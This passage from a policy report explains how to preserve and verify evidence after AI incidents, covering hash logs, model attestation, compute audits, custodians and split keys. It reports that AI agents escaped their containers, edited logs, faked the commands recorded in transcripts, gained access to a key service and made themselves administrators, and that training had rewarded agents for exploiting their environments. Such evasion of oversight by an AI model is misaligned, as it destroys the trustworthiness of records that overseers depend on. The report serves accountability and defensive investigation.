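The developer can also prove that entry 3 belongs to the log without showing the other entries. It gives the investigator entry 3 and the hashes d58 and 93f. The investigator hashes the entry to get 0b9, combines that with d58 to get 2a6, and combines 93f with 2a6 to get c17. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to this proof. A log of 80 million events needs about 3 KB of proof, according to work cited in *Right to History* (2026).

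A log is append-only if the developer can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without detection. An investigator who has yesterday's root and a few extra hashes can check that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify secure websites, already does this for billions of certificates.

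### Lodging hashes with an outside body

A hash tree offers little protection against the developer that runs it. The developer could alter entry 3, rebuild the tree and claim that the root had always been 48e. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust an operator that controls its own log. The developer therefore has to give the root to someone else before it has any reason to change the log.

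Every night, the developer could calculate the root hash of its logs and send it to a regulator or a timestamping service. The service adds the time, signs the root and the time together, and returns the result as a receipt. This receipt is called a trusted timestamp, and the technical standard RFC 3161 sets out its format. A year of daily SHA-256 roots takes up less than 12 KB, and the outside body cannot use them to work out what the logs contain.

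A hash can reveal the contents of a short entry. If an entry can only read "filter on" or "filter off", anyone who receives its hash as part of a proof can hash both versions and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a random number to each entry before hashing it, as *MemMark* (2026) does in its records of changes to agents' memory. This also helps with privacy, because when a user has a right to deletion, the developer can delete the entry and its random number but keep the hash. Investigators can still verify the rest of the tree and see that an entry is gone.

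The developer has to start lodging hashes before an incident because a hash can only reveal changes made after someone outside receives it. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July 2026, after agents had gained the power to alter it. Hashing the copy that day could only have revealed later changes. If OpenAI had lodged a root every night from 8 July, METR could have checked whether anyone had altered the earlier messages. Nobody can reconstruct a deleted message from a root, so the developer also needs a second copy of the evidence.

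Daily lodging also leaves a gap, because agents that break in at noon could rewrite the morning's entries before the developer sends the root at midnight. Hourly lodging would shorten the gap with almost no extra effort. An older method by the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey protects entries written before a break-in, even on a machine the attacker controls. *NovaFabric* (2026) cites it in its design for sealing agents' records. In this method, the machine authenticates each entry with a secret key, derives a new key from the old one, then erases the old one. An attacker who arrives at noon cannot recover the key used at 11:00, so an 11:00 entry will fail the check if the attacker alters it.

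### Checking that the records were true when written

If an agent writes a false line and the developer hashes it a second later, every later check will succeed, because the hash shows only that nobody has changed the line since then.

The best protection is to keep the recording system out of reach of the agents it records. In July, some agents edited log files inside their own containers, the isolated environments in which they ran. METR found that these edits did not affect the transcripts it read, because a different mechanism had recorded them.

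Some agents still put false entries in those transcripts. They broke out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine and interfered with the program that ran their commands, so an agent could appear to issue one command while the machine ran another. The agents could not reach the recorder, but it received its information from a program they controlled. METR notes that the agents' preparations were visible in the transcript, so investigators can search for them even when the false entries look normal.

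A developer should record important events in several places that no single agent can control. For example, a separate machine could record network traffic while the servers that agents contact keep their own logs. If a transcript shows an agent waiting for ten minutes while the network recorder shows it sending two gigabytes of data, the transcript is wrong. The developer should send these records to storage that allows new entries but no changes to existing ones. The staff who run the test should not have the credentials to override that setting, since people can falsify logs too.

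### Model version attestation

A transcript can record a model's output accurately but name the wrong model. In an example about financial advice in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, the regulator has only conversations and the version names that the provider reported, and later learns that the provider has updated the model. If the regulator tests the new version, it can't be sure that this is the model that caused the harm.

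Model version attestation would settle this by tying each response, when the model produces it, to the exact model and conditions behind it. The paper treats this as a missing capability, and the EU's AI Act does not define one. A basic version could work as follows:

1. Before using a model, the developer registers the hash of its weights and every setting that affects its output. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which develops proofs of what a model computed, lists several that are easy to forget. They include the version of the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the rule for choosing each token and the version of the serving software.
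2. Each time the model responds, the serving system signs a receipt containing the time, the registration number, and hashes of the full input and output.
3. The developer adds the receipts to a hash tree and lodges the root with an outside body.

An investigator with the full conversation could then find the matching receipt and ask for that exact configuration.

A signature shows who issued a receipt, but a developer could sign a receipt for one model while running another that is cheaper to run. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check in which an investigator runs a trusted copy of the registered model on the recorded input and scores how well each recorded token fits the claimed weights, settings and random seed. Small numerical differences are normal, so the investigator combines the scores from many tokens before deciding whether the output matches. A good match shows that the registered model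 could have produced the text. *Seal, Then Sample* warns that even a mathematical proof of such a replay is not evidence that the earlier run took place. The receipt from the time of the incident is some evidence that it did.

### Finding what is missing

Numbering log entries exposes deletions but not events that nobody recorded. To find those events, investigators need a second source, preferably one that another organisation created for its own purposes.

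Computing bills can help show whether a developer's records are complete, because every agent needs chips to run on. Suppose a developer's job schedule for one week lists 40,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), but its cloud provider billed it for 48,000. The other 8,000 might be idle time or runs that the developer left out of the schedule.

Power use can help distinguish between these explanations. At an assumed 0.7 kilowatts per busy chip and 0.1 per idle chip, the chips would have used about 5,600 kilowatt-hours over the unexplained hours if they were working, but only 800 if they were idle. A developer that owns its data centre, and so has no cloud bill, usually still gets an electricity bill from another company.

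These checks work better for large discrepancies than small ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025) propose power meters as one way to check whether declared work accounts for all the computing in a data centre. They say estimating how much power a job should use is an unsolved problem, and they expect developers could get around such checks until research improves them. Their proposals also cover only thousands of chips running for months, and many incidents are much smaller. If power readings for a centre with 50,000 chips are accurate to 2%, about 1,000 chips could be running unnoticed. After an incident, bills for individual accounts and machines would be more useful than the centre's total.

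Baker and colleagues also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need little new technology. For example, an engineer could tell investigators about a second test cluster that they might otherwise spend weeks finding by comparing meter readings.

The victim's logs offer a finer check, because every hostile action in them should have a counterpart in the developer's transcripts. Suppose the victim recorded 17,600 actions, about as many as in Hugging Face's timeline. Investigators pick 400 at random and find 388 of them in the transcripts, which is 97%. With *p* as that share and *n* as the sample size, the usual 95% margin of error is

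1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.97 × 0.03 / 400) ≈ 0.017

The transcripts therefore probably cover between 95.3% and 98.7% of the actions, which leaves roughly 230 to 830 actions missing. The margin of error for METR's final sample, in August, was about three times as wide, mainly because that sample contained only 100 messages. Halving a margin of error requires a sample four times as large.

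This formula fails if investigators find every sampled item, because it then gives a margin of zero. A simple replacement is to divide three by the sample size. If investigators find all 300 sampled actions, up to 1% of the total could still be missing.

Investigators have to draw the sample themselves, from records that the developer did not select. They should also sample each day separately, because an overall average can hide a cluster of missing records. If 3% are missing, they might all come from the hour in which agents stole the passwords. Sampling a known victim's logs also won't reveal an attack on someone who hasn't noticed it yet.

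### Weight snapshots

Training happens inside the developer's own systems, so there is usually no victim's log to compare with the developer's training records. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes using the chips as a source of evidence. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in memory. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would save a copy of that part and store the copy's hash where the developer cannot change it. The timing has to be random, or the developer could swap in false weights just before each copy.

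Inspectors would later choose chips at random and ask for records of the training that produced the saved weights. They would rerun short stretches of that training on computers that both sides trust and check that the resulting weights are close to those in the next checkpoint. The developer would also have submitted a hash of its data and settings before training began, when it could not yet know which weights it would have to explain.

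Inspectors would not have to visit every chip. If a share *q* of the chips hold evidence of an undeclared training run, checking *s* of them finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*

If *q* is 2%, checking 114 chips gives a 90% chance of success. Shavit's full calculation also accounts for how rarely each chip saves a copy. For a developer with 100,000 chips, 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. Catching a run 13 times as large would take only 60 inspections a year.

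The proposal depends on security features that many older chips lack. Someone with unlimited physical access can also defeat a chip's protections, so inspectors would have to look for signs of tampering in person. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated this kind of logging as moderately feasible and estimated that it was one to five years away.

A preservation duty could already require developers to hash each checkpoint as they save it, along with the training data and settings, and lodge the hashes with an outside body. Shavit suggests that companies start publishing such hashes voluntarily. The hashes would keep a developer from altering the records of a declared training run undetected, though they would not reveal a secret run.

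### Proof of training data

Matching hashes would not show that the listed data really produced the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a way to test this:

1. Before training, the developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to generate the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character would produce a completely different order, so a false dataset would not fit the checkpoints.
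2. The developer saves checkpoints during training and gives them to the investigators with the data and code.
3. The investigators test what the model remembers. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. They measure its average error on text it has never seen and subtract its error on the text it supposedly just learned. The difference should jump at the first checkpoint after that text.
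4. They look for unusually large changes between checkpoints and rerun the suspicious stretches.

The researchers tested this mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The memory effect appeared where they expected it, and it was clearer in a model with a billion parameters. Their new tests, which used 1% of the data, took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, and rerunning suspicious stretches of training takes more.

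| Attempted deception | Result |
|---|---|
| Join two training runs and present them as one | Detected: the weights change abruptly, and the model doesn't remember the earlier data |
| Invent checkpoints by averaging real ones | Detected: the expected memory effect is missing |
| Claim data that the model never saw | The memory test flags it, and rerunning the stretch can confirm it |
| Secretly add data to one stretch | The memory test misses it, because investigators don't know which text to try; weight changes and reruns exposed additions of 5% computer code or 50% similar text |
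| Add a modest amount of data to a few stretches | Not detected |
| Make small changes to the weights, for example to insert a hidden trigger | Not detected |

Choi and colleagues call the tests a first proposal and do not claim that they cover every attack. A developer might combine several deceptions, or hide a large change in the weights by training more slowly than it reported.

The most serious limit for incident investigations is that the developer can't hash reinforcement learning data in advance. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so the data doesn't exist until it makes them. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, so investigators of the July attack would probably want to check this part of the training most.

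*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), a later paper, describes a system that adds an entry to a signed, append-only record at every update of the model during training. Each entry contains a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after the update and a hash of the data. The system replays randomly chosen updates, so a developer that falsifies many of them will probably get caught. An investigator can also ask whether training used a particular document, such as a guide to breaking into servers.

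For a model with about two billion parameters, the recording slowed training by up to 19% and used up to 11% more memory. That would be a heavy burden for a leading developer. Shavit argued that companies would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. The fast version of the system also assumes that a developer cannot forge or modify a disguised program running on its own machines, which is a strong assumption about a company with skilled engineers and months to work on it.

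Full cryptographic proofs would remove that assumption, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proving training as substantially harder than proving a single output. Liu and Sharma report that one such method needs up to a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters. Alternatively, a separate platform could run the training and sign hashes of the data and the finished model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) built a prototype that so far handles only fairly simple models for tables and images.

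### Why a preserved model may behave differently

Even with the right weights, investigators may fail to reproduce what the model did. If the developer recorded the original random seed, investigators can reuse it to make the model's random token choices repeatable.

Rounding is harder to control. A chip that kept only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would round 100.8 to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order in which they add numbers can depend on how many requests they are handling at once. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

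If a rerun produces a different token once in 10,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer has about a 90% chance of coming out the same, and a 100,000-token transcript has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. Many of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

Investigators can reduce the difference by restoring as many of the original conditions as possible.

| What to restore | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer and serving software | A small update can change the output |
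| Numerical precision | Running a model with fewer digits is cheaper but changes the results |
| Temperature, limits on token choice and random seed | They control the deliberate randomness |
| Type and number of chips, and requests handled together | They affect the order of the sums |
| System prompt, filters and routing | A service may send similar requests to different models |
| Retrieved documents, tool results and the date | A live website or another agent may respond differently now |

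Some researchers are trying to make chips produce identical results every time. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) cites one such effort, which controls the sources of variation in the hardware. Until chips do this routinely, investigators shouldn't expect a long run to repeat word for word.

Measuring how often the behaviour happens is more useful than trying to reproduce the transcript exactly. Investigators can give the model the recorded text up to just before a harmful decision, then let it continue many times. If it tries to use the stolen password in 60 of 200 attempts, the original action was not a fluke, even if no attempt matches the transcript word for word.

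Failing to reproduce the behaviour is weaker evidence. If a model does something once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 200 attempts has an 82% chance of missing it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test, enough for a one-in-a-thousand behaviour to appear dozens of times.

### A checklist for claims that nothing was lost

A developer that can't answer one of these questions may have nothing to hide, but investigators should put less weight on its claim.

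1. **What does "nothing" cover?** Ask for an inventory of systems, dates and types of record. It should include machines that the developer has since wiped or repaired.
2. **Who outside the company received the first hash, and when?** Someone could have changed the files before that time. Recalculate the hashes yourself.
3. **Who could write to the logs?** Look for agents, administrators or test staff who could have altered either the log or the program that supplied its information.
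4. **Which model produced each transcript?** A version name is weak evidence. A signed receipt from the time, tied to registered weights and settings, is much stronger.
5. **What could the recording system not capture?** Ask about restarts, outages, full disks and customers with zero data retention.
6. **Do the job schedules agree with the bills?** The developer should be able to explain unlisted chip-hours with records from the time.
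7. **How did the developer search for the evidence?** A search by machine and date is safer than one for signs of wrongdoing, which finds only what the searcher already suspects.
8. **How much of someone else's record appears in the developer's?** Draw a random sample from the logs of the victim or cloud provider, and report the margin of error.
9. **What has the developer deleted since the incident began?** Compare its written notes with the deletion logs, and check that scheduled deletion stopped when the developer says it did.

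## Who should hold the evidence

Hashes can't restore deleted evidence, so a preservation duty also has to specify who will keep copies. The developer already has the evidence but may have a reason not to keep it, and anyone else who receives a copy might leak it.

### The missing data from the Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone and said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

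In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui use court records to trace what happened to the evidence. The car automatically sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected. Once Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. When the survivor and the victim's family sued, Tesla said it did not have the data. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy in the central database.

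The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computer. About two months after the crash, an investigator had taken it to a Tesla service centre, where a technician gave him a file and said the file was corrupted. In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the computer. A hacker working with them found the snapshot in a forensic copy within minutes, and confirmation that Tesla had received it.

Tesla later said in court that it had had the data on its servers all along but had not been able to find it. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. He also said the recording helped Tesla, because it showed that the driver had time to react. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering the data.

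In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% liable for a fatal crash and responsible for $243 million in damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to throw it out, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026).

Even by Tesla's own account, the company failed for years to find evidence it held. A 2025 order in the case from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes how Tesla's system unpacks each snapshot on arrival and spreads the files across its servers. An AI developer could lose transcripts in much the same way unless it keeps an inventory.

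The police had a second copy of the data for five years but couldn't read it. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety expert, explained in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a memory card inside the main computer holds the data in a proprietary format from which it is very hard to extract. A custodian of AI evidence would therefore need the software to read the transcripts and run the model, as well as the files.

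Examining the original can also destroy it. Tesla proposed turning the computer on to see what it held. A forensic engineer for the plaintiffs testified that turning it on starts automatic processes, which can include software updates, and puts the snapshot at risk. For the same reason, responders should rerun an AI agent only on a separate copy.

### Five possible custodians

A good custodian would protect evidence from tampering and theft, take custody of it quickly, and not cost too much. A rival state would also have to believe that the custodian had not altered anything.

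In the first hours, the developer is the only realistic choice. Its staff can suspend deletion within minutes, and the evidence can stay on site, so an incident hold adds little risk of theft. But the developer can lose evidence through confusion, as Tesla says it did, or destroy it deliberately, and outsiders may never learn which happened. A hold at the developer suits every kind of evidence for the first day or so, but after that it suits mainly bulky records such as training data, provided the developer has already stored their hashes elsewhere.

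Sealing the evidence at the developer's site gives outsiders some control without moving anything. The developer would copy the evidence to drives in a locked room, and an outside body would fit numbered seals, install a camera and hold the only password that permits deletion. This works well for weights because it doesn't create a second site they could be stolen from. But a seal reveals a break-in without preventing one, and a company facing ruin might destroy the drives and accept the penalty. The company could also put the wrong files in the room, so the outside body has to check the files' hashes before it seals the door.

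A private escrow agent is a company that holds something for others under agreed conditions. Software firms already use them to store source code in case a supplier goes bankrupt. An agent could receive copies of transcripts, system prompts and change logs every night, and these copies would survive if the developer went out of business. The 1,300 transcripts from the July intrusion would be about 26 GB, by the earlier estimate, and a one-gigabit connection could send them in under four minutes. An agent paid by developers has a reason to be lenient with them, but a regulator could fix this by choosing the agent and charging developers a levy to pay for it.

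A national authority can demand evidence and punish a refusal, which no escrow agent can do. It is the natural custodian for staff messages, compute records and logs with personal data, because courts and privacy regulators already supervise how governments handle such material. It is less trustworthy when the government has a stake in the outcome. The government may be one of the developer's customers, or its intelligence agencies may want a model that is good at hacking. A state can also destroy evidence deliberately, as the KGB reportedly did with hospital records in Sverdlovsk.

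An international body has the best chance of convincing a rival state, since no single government could order it to delete anything. But governments would have to create it first, and staff from dozens of countries would make it an attractive target for spies. A developer's home government would almost certainly refuse to give it readable weights. The body could start by holding hashes, inventories and one share of an encryption key, which would be no use to a thief on their own.

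| Custodian | Risk of tampering | Risk of theft | Speed | Cost | Acceptable to a rival state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer under an incident hold | High | No new copy to steal | Minutes | Very low | No |
| Sealed at the developer's site | Medium; destruction is still possible | Slightly higher | Days | Low | Perhaps, if it helps control the seal |
| Private escrow agent | Low if the developer doesn't choose the agent | Depends on the agent | Hours, with a contract already in place | Low to medium | Perhaps, if the agent is based elsewhere |
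| National authority | Low, unless the state has a stake | Medium; the state itself may use what it holds | Hours to weeks | Medium | Rarely |
| International body | Low | High for readable weights | Weeks, and years to set up | High | Most likely |

Since none of the five does well on every test, a duty should divide the evidence among them and set a time for each transfer. For example, the developer could hold everything for the first 24 hours, then send transcripts to an escrow agent or authority and have the weights sealed within a week.

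### What air accident rules show

ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, sets out the international rules for air accidents in *Annex 13* (2024) to the Chicago Convention of 1944. The state where an aircraft crashes must protect the evidence and keep the wreckage in safe custody for as long as investigators need it. This includes guarding against theft, decay and unauthorised access, and photographing anything that might disappear. The state also leads the investigation unless it delegates the job, and the lead investigator has unrestricted control over the wreckage and flight recorders.

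Four other states have a right to take part: those where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the one where its operator is based. They can ask for the wreckage to be left undisturbed, as far as is practical, until their representatives arrive. Each representative can examine the wreckage, attend the read-out of the recorders and receive copies of relevant documents. Advisers from the manufacturer can come too. An expert from the company that designed the aircraft may therefore study the evidence without controlling it.

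The annex also covers disputes in which a court and the investigators both want the flight recorders. A court official can carry the recordings to the laboratory, so the court keeps custody. An official could accompany a drive of AI transcripts to a foreign laboratory in the same way.

The annex's rule about which state leads an investigation fits AI badly. An aircraft's wreckage usually lies where it crashed, but the evidence about an AI agent may be on a different continent from the harm. Suppose a US developer's agents, running on servers in Ireland, damage a hospital's systems in Brazil. A rule based on where the harm occurred would put Brazil in charge of evidence it doesn't have. For crashes outside any state's territory, the annex gives the lead to the state where the aircraft is registered. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the developer's home state, which Brazil might not trust.

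It would be better to leave custody with the states that have the evidence and make Brazil a full participant. Under the annex, a state whose citizens died has fairly limited rights. Its expert can visit the scene, receive facts approved for release and follow the investigation's progress. But a state that supplies information on request can appoint a full representative, although the lead state may limit that representative to relevant matters. Brazil would qualify by supplying the hospital's logs.

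The right to copies also needs an exception for model weights, because anyone with a copy of the weights has the model, whereas nobody can build an airliner from the documents in an accident file.

Under the US National Transportation Safety Board's rules (NTSB, 2022), an airline has to preserve the wreckage and records from an accident until the board takes custody of them. Until then, people can move the wreckage only to free someone, prevent further damage to the wreckage or protect the public, and they should record its original position if possible. The airline also has to keep its internal memos about the accident until the board allows otherwise. Once the board has custody, it alone decides when and how to test the evidence. A duty for AI incidents could follow the same sequence, with the developer responsible for the files until an outside custodian has accepted and checked them.

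The board also relies on help from the companies involved. It has only about 400 employees, according to NTSB's *The Party System*, so it brings in manufacturers and other organisations with useful expertise as parties to its investigations. NTSB explains that their specialists help establish the facts, but the board does its own analysis. It excludes lawyers, anyone pursuing a claim and, where practicable, people directly involved in the accident. A party that withholds information can lose its party status, and one that reviews its own procedures after the accident has to share the findings.

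A party system would have suited the July intrusion well. METR's team needed OpenAI's engineers to find and explain the records, but OpenAI set the terms of the review. Under a party system, the engineers would have followed the investigators' instructions. However, the NTSB can share one party's confidential information with the others, which is a problem when AI developers compete directly. A rival should therefore become a party only if its own systems were involved, and should see only what it needs for its part in the investigation.

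### How chemical weapons inspectors divide samples

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets sampling rules for inspections where the state and the inspectors may distrust each other. The state's representatives normally take the samples, at the inspectors' request and in front of them. Inspectors analyse samples on site where possible, and the state can watch. It can also keep a portion or a duplicate of every sample. If samples leave the site, at least two laboratories analyse them, and any leftover material goes back to the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's Director-General chooses the laboratories and has primary responsibility for the samples' security and integrity. The convention's paragraphs on samples require the Director-General to set strict rules for collecting, handling and transporting samples, but don't mention seals.

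The duplicate protects both sides. The inspected state can test its own portion if it claims that someone contaminated a sample in transit, and the two laboratories can contradict the state if it invents a result. AI investigators could likewise leave the developer a copy of everything they take. A hash would serve as the seal, letting both sides check that their copies still match.

According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, laboratories usually need accreditation under an international quality standard to be designated. They also have to pass regular tests of how well they process and analyse samples, maintain the chain of custody and report results. They normally need three A grades, or two As and a B, in their three most recent tests. A laboratory whose designation is suspended or withdrawn no longer receives authentic samples (OPCW, 2026).

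AI evaluation laboratories could face a similar test. An organiser would train a small model to misbehave in a known way, perhaps by stealing a password when a certain phrase appears in its input, and send it to each laboratory along with harmless models. Laboratories that missed the behaviour, or reported it in the harmless models, would not receive real evidence until they had improved. After a serious incident, at least two laboratories that had passed would examine the model involved, and neither the developer nor its government would choose them.

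A chemical sample is eventually used up by testing, but two AI laboratories given full copies of a model's weights would each have a working model indefinitely. The laboratories should therefore take turns testing the weights where they are already stored, and receive copies of only the logs.

### Splitting the key to stored weights

Divided custody can prevent any one party from opening the model weights. The encrypted weights stay at one site, five parties each hold a share of the key, and any three of them can combine their shares to decrypt the weights. The five might be the developer, its home state's authority, a foreign state's authority, an escrow agent and an international body.

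The usual method, Shamir's secret sharing, relies on the fact that three points determine a curve of a certain type, while two do not. Suppose the key is 11 and all sums wrap round at 17, much as hours wrap round at 12 on a clock. The machine that creates the key picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and uses them to draw the curve

*f*(*x*) = 11 + 1*x* + 3*x*²

Party 1 receives *f*(1), party 2 receives *f*(2), and so on. For party 2, the sum is 11 + 2 + 12 = 25, which wraps round to 8. The five shares are 15, 8, 7, 12 and 6.

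Parties 1, 2 and 3 can now recover the key by calculating

3 × 15 − 3 × 8 + 7 = 28

which wraps round to 11. Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer. Parties 1 and 2 alone know only that the key is 21 plus party 3's share. That share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the key could be too, and their two shares reveal nothing about it. Real keys are far too large to guess.

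The handover has to happen in front of all five parties:

1. They hash the weights and compare the result with the hash that the developer lodged before the incident.
2. A machine with no network connection creates the key, encrypts the weights and splits the key.
3. Each party stores its share on its own device and gives the others a hash of the share.
4. Three of them open the file as a test and check the hash of the weights again.
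5. They destroy the machine's memory and drives, so that nobody has the whole key.

A split key does not keep the weights secret from the developer, who had them before the ceremony and could have kept another copy. Encryption also does not prevent someone from deleting the stored copy. A second encrypted copy, held by a different custodian in a different building, would reduce that risk and cost about $40 a month to store, by the earlier estimate.

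### When a party refuses, loses its share or colludes

Any three of the five parties can open the file, so it takes three refusals to block an investigation. A party could also disguise its refusal by handing over a false number and claiming that the system had failed, but checking the number against the hash of its share would expose this.

Suppose each party has a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to help and a 5% chance of giving its share to a thief, independently of the others. These figures are invented, but they let us compare different rules.

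| Rule | Chance that investigators can't open the file | Chance that a thief can get the key |
|---|---|---|
| One party has the whole key | 10% | 5% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Four of five | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| All five | 41% | Less than 0.0001% |

Requiring three of five keys is safer than relying on a single key on both counts, while requiring all five would make a lockout quite likely. But if the developer, the regulator and the escrow agent are all American, the US government could order all three to open the file or to refuse, so no state should have authority over more than two of the five keyholders.

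The developer's home state will object that three outsiders could then open its company's most valuable model without permission. But a veto over the key would let it block any investigation. A compromise is to keep both encrypted copies on its territory. Outsiders could assemble the key but would still have to come to the site to use it. The home state could refuse them entry, but everyone would know it had.

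The parties should treat a lost share as stolen, even though one share is useless by itself. They can replace all five shares without assembling the key, by adding to each share a number from a second random curve that starts at zero. The key stays the same, but old shares don't work with new ones. Each holder has to erase their old share, because any three old shares would still reveal the key.

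Collusion is harder to detect, because three dishonest parties could rebuild the key in private without leaving any sign on the file. They would still need a copy of the file, so access to the storage site has to be controlled separately, with its own log and seals. If the other parties discover the plot before the colluders copy the encrypted file, they can re-encrypt the weights with a new key, but this doesn't protect a copy already taken. The parties should also re-encrypt the weights after every legitimate opening, since the machine that opened the file will have held the whole key.

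### Deleting or storing a dangerous model

Some people will object that deleting a model that breaks into other companies is the safest option. The risk of keeping it is serious and grows with time. If a readable copy has a 2% chance of being stolen each year, the chance over ten years is about 18%. With two such copies at separate sites, the chance that at least one is stolen in that time is about 33%.

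There is little public evidence of how well AI companies protect stored weights. The July intrusion raises doubts about the security of the systems around them, although it doesn't show that anyone could have taken weights. OpenAI reports that the agents that took over a cluster of its machines on 19 July also obtained login tokens for the service that stores its passwords and keys. In a separate run, agents based on another internal model found an encrypted signing key in a part of the package server that anyone could read without logging in, along with the material needed to decrypt it, which was left over from earlier agents' activity. The agents in this run decrypted the key and made themselves administrators.

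An encrypted file is only as safe as the place where its key is stored. OpenAI has locked away the checkpoints from the July attack, but its own agents have reached its key service, so it can't be sure that encryption alone will keep the agents out.

| Option | What a thief would need | What investigators could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the weights | Another copy, or the means to train a similar model | Study logs and training records, but not test the model | Irreversible, and hard to prove |
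| Keep them encrypted on a networked server | The file and the key | Test the model within hours | An intruder may find both on the same network |
| Keep them encrypted on disconnected drives | Physical access and the key | Test the model after someone fetches the drives | Drives fail, and insiders can still reach them |

Deleting the model removes less risk than it seems to, because the developer still has the training data, code and related checkpoints, and could probably build a similar one. The developer also can't prove that no other copy exists. OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family days after it had locked down the rest. Deletion would prevent investigators from testing the model but wouldn't remove any copy that had already been stolen.

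For most dangerous models, the best option is encrypted storage on disconnected drives with a split key. Someone should check the drives' hashes every year and replace failing drives. An investigation would start a little later, but no attacker could reach the weights over the internet. Networked storage makes sense only while investigators are using the model regularly.

In a few cases deletion may still be right, for example if a model could help an ordinary criminal make a biological weapon and nobody has a sufficiently secure site. The developer should not decide this alone, and outside investigators should have a chance to test the model first. A split key makes deletion easy, because if any three of the five parties destroy their shares, the other two can't rebuild the key. Every copy encrypted with it then becomes unreadable, including copies nobody knows about.

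## How foreign investigators could examine evidence without taking secrets away

After three keyholders open a preserved model, foreign investigators have to examine it without taking it away. They need enough evidence to test the developer's account of the incident. The developer fears losing its weights and training methods to competitors, and its government fears that foreign spies will learn how to break into the developer's systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, says an ideal scheme would prove that a party is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. The investigators have secrets too, such as the layout of the hospital network that the agents attacked.

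### What the evidence gives away

Investigators rarely need a record in its most revealing form. The table lists suggested first requests, and investigators can ask for more if the response doesn't answer their question.

| Evidence | What it could give away | Less revealing form |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Stolen passwords, working attacks, and reasoning that a competitor could use to train its own model | Excerpts with passwords masked, and counts of each behaviour |
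| System prompts and filter settings | Ways around the safeguards | The rules that applied to the incident |
| Weights | The whole model | Answers to queries, or results of agreed tests |
| Training data and settings | Methods to copy, personal data and hazardous information | Results of a search for similar behaviour in training |
| Compute records | The size and timing of unreleased projects | Totals for the machines and dates involved |
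| Staff messages | Business plans and legal advice | Messages about the incident only |
| Network and access records | Routes into the developer's systems | A diagram of the machines that the agents reached |

The less revealing form usually requires investigators to trust whoever prepared it. A count of behaviours is only useful if investigators can check how it was made, so most of the methods below let them check a summary without anyone handing over the underlying material.

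### Managed access at chemical and nuclear sites

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that it names. The treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the procedure:

1. The inspected state learns which site the team will visit at least 12 hours before the team enters the country.
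2. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The inspectors begin their own watch when they reach the perimeter, normally within 36 hours of arrival.
3. Site staff brief the inspectors and point out sensitive areas that have nothing to do with the suspicion. The inspectors write a plan, and the two sides negotiate access to each place.
4. The inspectors get inside within 108 hours of arriving in the country. They then have up to 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more.

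A developer could delete a lot of data in 108 hours, so the incident hold must be in force before investigators request access. The nearest equivalent to monitoring a site's exits would be a live record of deletions and large outgoing transfers, which an outside body could start receiving as soon as it requested access.

The inspected state can cover equipment, remove papers from offices and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, so that a sample doesn't reveal a commercial recipe. It can also ask inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering them all. An AI developer could similarly black out settings in a training script that are unrelated to the incident, or let investigators pick 50 out of 1,000 training runs to examine.

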